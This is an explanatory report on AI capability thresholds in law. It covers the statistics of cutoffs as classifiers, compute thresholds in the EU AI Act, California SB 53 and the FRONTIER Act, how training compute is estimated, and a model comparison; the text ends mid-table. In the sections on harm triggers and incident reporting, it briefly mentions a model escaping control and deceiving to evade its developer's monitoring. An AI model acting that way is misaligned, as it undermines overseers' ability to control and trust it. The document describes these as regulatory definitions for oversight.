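# Statistical soundness and legibility in AI capability thresholds

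## What do soundness and legibility mean for a threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, or of a stand-in for ability, at which a rule begins to apply to an AI model. Lawmakers use thresholds to place extra duties on only a few models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group prepared for the state, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Thresholds are also common outside AI. US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and the EU places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

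The statistical soundness of a threshold is how well its measure tracks what it should, how consistent the results are when the measurement is repeated, and how accurately it sorts models above and below the line. Legibility is how easily lawmakers, the public, developers, officials and courts can understand the threshold, apply it and check the result. A threshold can be high in one quality and low in the other.

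Every threshold also has a trigger, the measured condition that activates the rule, and a consequence, the duty or ban that follows. In the EU's AI Act, the trigger is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps used to train a model. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the consequence is that the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A trigger too crude to justify a ban may still be good enough to justify requiring notification. Heim and Koessler use this point to defend compute as an initial filter that brings models to officials' attention, but they reject it as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

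Four kinds of trigger are common. A compute cutoff covers any model whose training used more than a set number of FLOP; Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the current cutoffs as 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. A pass rate is the share of test tasks that a model completes correctly, so a rule might apply once a model finds, say, 60% of the planted flaws in a set of programs. A red-line capability describes in words something a model must not be able to do without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of providing clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A composite index combines several test scores into one number using a stated formula. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes close to one by defining frontier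 AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of tests, though a working index would also need a list of the tests and a weight for each.

### The threshold as a classifier

Whatever its trigger, a threshold either covers a model or doesn't, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless model that the threshold covers, and a false negative is a dangerous model that it misses.

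Both errors arise even when nobody makes a mistake. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains why with a simplified example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. Here healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either group. A doctor who treats everyone at 30 or above will treat some healthy people and leave some sick people untreated. Moving the cutoff reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the doctor needs a measure on which the two groups overlap less.

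Suppose a law places extra duties on any model that a measure flags as dangerous, and the measure sorts 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones correctly. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, the measure flags 9 of them and misses 1. It also flags 9 of the 90 harmless models, so half of the 18 models with extra duties are harmless. That share is larger when dangerous models are rarer. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the measure still flags 9 of them, but it also flags 99 harmless ones, so only one flagged model in twelve is dangerous.

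Where the threshold should be set depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the regulator can choose a high, middle or low threshold on the same measure. The numbers are again invented, and the last three columns show the total harm from errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 2, 10 or 50.

| Line | Dangerous caught | Dangerous missed | Harmless flagged | Harm if a miss counts 2 | Harm if a miss counts 10 | Harm if a miss counts 50 |
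|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 152 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 59 |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

For the same measure, the high line is best when a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the middle line when it is ten times as bad, and the low line when it is fifty times as bad.

Swets and colleagues give the general formula. Let S be the smallest gain that justifies loosening the rule: the percentage points of dangerous models it must newly catch for each further percentage point of harmless models it flags. Then

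S = (share of models that are harmless ÷ share of models that are dangerous) × (benefit of clearing a harmless model + loss from a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of catching a dangerous model + loss from a miss).

In the invented example, the first ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. If the benefits are zero and a miss counts as 10, S is 0.9. Moving from the middle line to the low one catches 10 more points of the dangerous group and flags about 23 more points of the harmless group, a ratio of about 0.43. This is below 0.9, so the move isn't worthwhile. If a miss counts as 50, S falls to 0.18 and the move is worthwhile, because 0.43 is above S.

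Medical statisticians often express the same trade-off as a probability. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is in effect treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a legislature that thinks missing a dangerous model is fifty times as bad as a false alarm should act once the chance of danger reaches one in 51, or about 2%.

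How much each error matters in this calculation depends largely on what a flagged developer has to do. The threshold can be low if the developer only has to file a form, because false alarms then do little harm, but it should be higher if the developer has to keep the model off the market. Much of the political argument over where to put a cutoff is about these consequences. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP on the grounds that it could burden smaller developers. His objection concerns the harm done by false positives, and its force depends on what the proposed law would make those developers do.

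The classifier view has a serious weakness when applied to AI, because counting errors requires knowing which models are dangerous. In medicine, surgery or autopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer, but AI has no such standard. The Frontier Model Forum cites the lack of historical data as one reason AI risk is so hard to estimate. Researchers who report error rates for an AI threshold must therefore use a stand-in for danger, such as a test score or an expert's opinion. Swets and colleagues point out that if a test's result helps decide what counts as the truth, the test will look more accurate than it is.

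### The parts of soundness

A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated. Both ideas come from psychometrics, the science of measuring minds, and several works apply them to AI tests, including the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025). A high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests of language models.

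A very large validity failure can go unnoticed in the scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that matched 194,955 questions from public tests to the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator could average all those tests into a very stable number that gave no direct evidence about loss of control.

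Reliability is a problem even for compute, which seems simple to count. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring it. They would count only the main training run, whereas a recital in the AI Act also counts compute used in later work to improve the model before release. A model near the threshold could therefore fall above or below it, depending on who does the counting.

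A measure that does well on average can still sort models incorrectly near the threshold, which is where the law depends on it. A bathroom scale that errs by two kilos can tell a child from an adult, but it is no use at a boxing weigh-in. Training compute easily separates a student project from a flagship model. The disputed cases are near the cutoff, where, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes of thresholds in general, risk changes continuously but the rule changes all at once.

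### Where "legibility" comes from

The term "legibility" in this sense comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments simplify what they govern in order to see it. Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) illustrates the idea with a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names are useful to locals because they show where the road goes. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher could not find a caller who gave only that name. The state calls the road Route 77, which identifies it unambiguously but doesn't show where it leads.

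Scott's other example is closer to a threshold. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, on the theory that bigger houses have more of them. An assessor could work out the tax by walking around the outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century. The count was a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about, and it was a good one until the tax gave people a reason to reduce it.

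The policy writer Dean Ball applied the word "legibility" to AI. Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how Western policymakers, caught off guard by the chatbots of 2022, quickly settled on compute thresholds to make AI legible to the state. Ball doubted that this legibility would last, since developers always want to cut the cost of compute. Ball added that Scott was describing how states work, not calling legibility good or bad.

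### Legible to whom?

Scott's road has two names because locals and officials need different things from a name. An AI threshold also has audiences with different needs, and there are at least three. Lawmakers and the public need to understand what the threshold means. A developer needs to tell in advance whether the rule will apply. An official or a court needs to check afterwards whether it applied.

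*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* covers the second and third of these with its practical criteria for choosing a measure, which are when a quantity first becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters because a rule about how to handle training data is of little use to a developer who discovers after release that it applied. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but learns a test score only once the model exists and the number of users only after release. On verification, the report cites an earlier New York law on AI as a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may not comply. The criteria leave out the first audience, the people who have to debate the threshold and vote on it.

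A threshold can easily have one of the three kinds of legibility without the others. Anyone given a figure for training compute can check it against the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but the number means little to most people. By Heim and Koessler's arithmetic, one Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so the threshold equals about 53,000 of these chips running at that speed for a week. This conversion may help an engineer plan, but a voter can't learn from it what the model can do.

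*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of confirming them. Heim and Koessler list external verification among the strengths of compute, because the companies that rent out the chips could confirm how much a developer used. But none of the three had set up such a check, so officials could tell whether a reported figure was below the threshold but couldn't confirm that it was accurate.

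By contrast, "helps a novice build a weapon" is easy to understand, and anyone can see why it matters, but it is hard to check. An official would have to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is enough, and whether to compare the model with a search engine or with nothing, and then run the trial. Companies that have adopted red lines of this kind often rely on their own private tests, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed one.

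A regulator can give up legibility without gaining soundness. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) rank compute as the easiest measure to take but the poorest guide to risk, put capabilities in between, and consider direct estimates of risk the best guide in principle. Aviation uses such estimates when it allows catastrophic failures no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But the three authors also call current risk estimates for AI highly unreliable, and reliability is part of soundness. The attempt by Anterola and colleagues to express thresholds as expected harm supports that judgment. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Their cyber thresholds start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.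 Replacing a compute cutoff with an estimate like that would give a regulator a measure closer to the real concern but harder for everyone to check, and it might well sort models no better.

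## Which thresholds do AI laws use, and why are they so simple?

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models. All four laws use training compute to identify the models they cover, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the states. Congress had not passed such a law, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, also uses a threshold of 10^26. The table lists these thresholds and the 2023 executive order in which the 10^26 figure first appeared.

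| Instrument | Measure | Number | Consequence | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | Over 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | State legislature, after a yearly review |
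| New York RAISE Act (as amended) and Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | State legislatures |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Training compute, then revenue and AI spending | Over 10^26 FLOP; then $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending; then $5 billion and $10 billion | Reports; then a safety framework and yearly audit; then continuing outside assessment | Commerce Department, upward only |
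| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce |

### The EU's presumption

The EU's threshold is less simple than it looks because it is based on capabilities, with training compute as a shortcut for assessing them. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the extra duties fall on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its developer shows otherwise.

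The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. Under Article 52, the developer may argue with the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, this means showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties remain.

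The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, by considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Another criterion is impact on the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex has no weights or formula for combining the criteria, so two officials could reach different answers about the same model. This discretion lets the Commission correct false negatives, but developers will find its decisions hard to predict.

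Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes 10^25 as an initial threshold and compute as one relevant approximation of capability. It calls for officials to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Article 51(3) lets the Commission do both. In August 2026, more than two years after the EU adopted the Act, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25.

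The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the number and explained how to count toward it. A developer can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. Or it can work from the model. For a common type of model, training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. By this formula a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30%, so a model close to the line may fall on either side of it without anyone breaking the rules.

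The same guidelines set two more round-number thresholds. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which keep improving, while the compute threshold stays fixed. EconoTimes puts the leading models of late 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP. A developer that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP has used about 1% of that compute and may have a good case for rebuttal, but it still has to notify the Commission and argue it. The presumption therefore applies to a growing number of models that the definition was not meant to cover.

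### California's line and its copies

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. Its definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and later work such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would count only the main run. The law also covers developers that have started training and intend to use that much compute.

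Every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, but the strictest apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue figure came out of bargaining. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's supporters made several changes "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The law now provides for a yearly review of the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

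According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, and it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models, and adopted California's language. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's behavior with a fraction of the compute, so New York's legislators gave up a protection against false negatives in exchange for a threshold that matches California's. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold.

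In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends the three states' general approach. He argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. Under these laws, a developer covered by mistake mostly has to publish and report.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but unlike the state laws, it applied a revenue test to "frontier developers" in general (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act moved the financial tests to its higher tiers, so anyone who trains or starts to train a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report for each new model.

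A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. It must publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and it must retain a licensed outside organization that can examine its records at any time. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter either of these tiers, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model.

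An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years. The bill requires this official to set each threshold so that it covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes others, accounting for advances in algorithms and hardware. But the official may only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the sensible correction would be to lower the compute threshold, which would require an act of Congress.

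The bill's harshest measure would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release. The Secretary could not do this on the basis of compute alone, and would first have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

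Trahan, a Democrat, led the July FRONTIER bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte and has since put forward a revised version without him as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. The July bill would have barred new state rules on the subjects it covers, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

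The sponsors of the two newer bills have publicized these powers more than the threshold that would trigger them. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, describes the target as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE outline in November. The announcement refers to frontier AI without giving a figure, and Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

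### A limit on growth

SAFE would also introduce a new kind of trigger. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Inputs such as chips and training compute can be counted, but measuring growth in capabilities requires a unit, and the quoted text doesn't give one. The company would "specify" the bounds, so it might also get to choose the unit.

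The choice of measure could decide whether a company complies with a rule that progress be no faster than last time. Suppose its three successive models solve 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of tasks. The share of tasks solved rises by 20 points at each step, so the company complies by that measure. But the second model cuts failures by a third and the third model cuts them by half, so the company breaks the rule if progress is measured by the proportional drop in failures.

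The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate and more modest bill, would have officials gather evidence first. It would direct CAISI to monitor capability trends, particularly how AI systems research and develop later AI models on their own, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

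### The dispute over 10^25

In late 2026 the American debate turned to whether the threshold should be ten times lower, at 10^25. David Sacks objected to that cutoff on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. Sacks compared the cutoff with the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models and said it would subject developers of less capable systems to rules meant for the most advanced. On this view, the rule would protect the companies it was supposed to restrain, because rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

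Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, but EconoTimes does not attribute the 10^25 figure to it. Critics of the draft had focused on other provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop a model. Well before Sacks spoke, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

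By Heim and Koessler's conversion, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8.9 million A100 chip-hours at the chips' rated speed. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $18 million, or about $45 million at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Newer chips do the same work for less. A startup could well spend that much, so Sacks is right that a 10^25 cutoff alone would reach smaller firms. The objection is much weaker if the law also has a size test, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do for their heavier duties. Europe has used the same cutoff since 2024 without a revenue minimum, though developers can try to rebut the classification.

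### Harm triggers and capability triggers

American frontier laws contain another pair of round numbers, 50 people and $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from control. State laws use similar wording, but even a careful summary can omit part of it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mentions deaths and damages but not serious injuries.

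These numbers describe the outcome that a covered developer must assess and try to prevent, whereas 10^26 is used to determine which developers the law covers. The harm figures would be hard to use for that purpose, because harm can be counted only after it happens and has to be forecast before then. A developer can look up how much compute it used, but it has to judge whether its model creates a "material risk" of 51 casualties, and experts may differ widely on that.

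Some of the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties are triggered by events, so they don't depend on a forecast. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill has four kinds of "critical safety incident" and that three of them require no harm. These three are theft of a model's weights (the learned values that make it work), loss of control, and deception by the model to get around its developer's monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such events are easier to recognize than a risk, although a company still has to notice them and admit to them.

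A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, rather than on compute or on harm already done. Legislators have mostly left companies to set these triggers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must state in its safety framework which thresholds it uses to decide that a model has a dangerous capability, and must assess its models against them. Regulations could set minimum requirements for the framework, but the developer would write the thresholds, so two companies could both comply while using different thresholds for the same danger. The EU is the exception because it has a capability standard in the law itself, but that standard is a comparison with other models and doesn't name any dangerous ability.

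### Where the round numbers came from

The American threshold began as a temporary default. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to define and update the technical conditions under which developers would have to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, reporting would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had used that much computation at the time. The threshold was a way to exempt existing models and cover the next generation.

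President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but legislators kept using its figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the compute thresholds in US bills to the order. The wording supports this, since both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act repeat the order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations". A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also uses 10^26. It would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory for developers above that threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. This is a much heavier duty than the reporting for which the figure was first chosen.

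The EU's threshold is less well documented, and the AI Act doesn't explain how it was derived. Its timing suggests that it was chosen by the same method, though the cutoff is lower. When negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, GPT-4 was the best-known leading model, and the research group Epoch AI has estimated that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A cutoff at 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 and very few other models, whereas the American cutoff was just above the training compute of every model then on sale.

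Both thresholds singled out a few models when they were set, and more models have passed them since. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center sees "no strong technical basis" for the definitions. That criticism is fair if it means nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^26. But a figure such as 1.3 × 10^26 would have had no better basis, and it would have suggested more precision than a power of ten does.

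The drafters said they wanted a short list of companies and a rule those companies could follow. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would focus on "the largest developers and most advanced models" and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A cosponsor, Scott Franklin, spoke of reaching only a "handful of companies". The sponsors also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, which favors using a number already in use. A compute threshold suits these aims well. In these statements, the sponsors made no claim about how accurately the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

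Legislators have also been reluctant to let officials replace the number with something better. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027. An early version gave this task to a new Frontier Model Division, but amendments in August 2024 removed that body and gave the task to the Government Operations Agency. SB 53 gives no agency this power, and its supporters removed the Attorney General's power over the definitions to win over opponents. A fixed number protects developers from regulators later widening the law's reach, which helps a bill pass but makes its threshold harder to correct.

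The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. Biden's 2023 order gave the Commerce Department a similar task, but Commerce had not replaced the order's interim compute threshold when Trump revoked the order fifteen months later.

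## How well does training compute separate the models that matter?

Training compute is a guide to ability because models trained with more of it predict text with fewer errors, and models that predict text better tend to do better on tests. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a much cruder guide to risk than to prediction error. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that compute easily separates the largest models from small ones, but often ranks models wrongly when their compute differs by a factor of ten or less.

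### Estimating the number

The 6 in the Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, comes from counting arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. That makes two operations plus four, or six per parameter per token.

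Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compares this with a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for long texts. That calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more.

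The formula uses the number of parameters that are active for each token, which can be far below the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold.

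The Commission's other method estimates training compute from the hardware used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at close to 10^15 operations a second. Training runs for language models typically achieve 20% to 60% of the rated speed. At 40%, these chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations and would pass the EU's threshold on the eighteenth day.

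For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the model is under the EU's threshold by the first method and over it by the second. The geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, which puts the model just under. A gap of more than tenfold would suggest that the developer had misreported something.

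New ways of computing could undermine both methods. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with one-bit operations that use much less energy, and Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the formula could then fall to about 0.16. They based this estimate on energy savings rather than a count of operations, so it is rough. If it is right, a model with Llama's parameters and training data would count as only 10^24 FLOP.

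### Which compute counts

A larger source of disagreement is which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Recital 111 of the AI Act also includes other work, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material tailored to the model's current state.

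| Compute spent on | AI Act, recital 111 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data that other models could reuse | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A larger model's outputs during distillation | Not named | Counts |
| Training that larger model | Not named | Doesn't count |
| Experiments that the developer discards | Not named | Doesn't count |

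Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25% as much compute as the main training run, according to Epoch AI. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps only the best one, it isn't obvious whether to count the compute for all 100 or just that one. Erben and colleagues would exclude compute used to generate synthetic data because the data remains useful for training other models, much like a dataset written by people, but they acknowledge that the recital includes it.

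DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher (the larger model it imitated) with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most of the useful computation went into the teacher, but neither a count of the small model's own training compute nor the JRC study's rule would include it. Adding the teacher's full training compute would also be odd, because a developer who distilled ten small models from one teacher would have to count the same compute ten times.

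Reinforcement learning can use far more compute to create training examples than to learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search and about 10^11 to learn from the move, so counting only the learning would have captured about 0.2% of the total. The JRC study would include the search because the games were tailored to the program's current level of play.

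Counting only the compute used in the main training run was more reasonable in 2024, when Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. DeepSeek-R1, a step-by-step reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20% of its training compute after the main run. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for this kind of reasoning training had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

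### Two models on either side of the EU's line

Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out two months apart in 2024. Both are now old, but their developers published enough to calculate their training compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the JRC, ran the same four tests on 33 models, including these two.

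| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | About 15.6 trillion | About 18 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Over | Under |
| GPQA-diamond (hard science questions) | 35.9% | 44.9% |
| MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 73.2% | 71.4% |
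| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 82.9% | 82.3% |

Training Qwen took about a fifth as much compute as training Llama. Qwen did clearly better in mathematics and probably better in science, where it led by 18 questions out of 198. Llama led in programming by one task out of 164. The EU's threshold puts extra duties on Llama's developer but not on Qwen's, although nothing in these scores suggests that Llama is more capable.

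Small differences in counting could also have put Qwen over the threshold. It needed another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 28% of its main run, which is close to the share that phi-4's developer used for synthetic data. A second estimate 1.4 times as high would also have put it over.

Epoch AI tested how closely training compute and test scores match by estimating several models' compute from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For Qwen, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the true amount and enough to put it over the EU's threshold.

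### A rough error count

We can also use the test results, together with Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, to estimate how often the EU's threshold misclassifies models. The estimate requires a standard for which models count as capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the four tests into one score and use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a reference model, whose score is the cutoff. The table counts later versions of listed models as listed.

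| | On Epoch AI's list above 10^25 | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at least as high as GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
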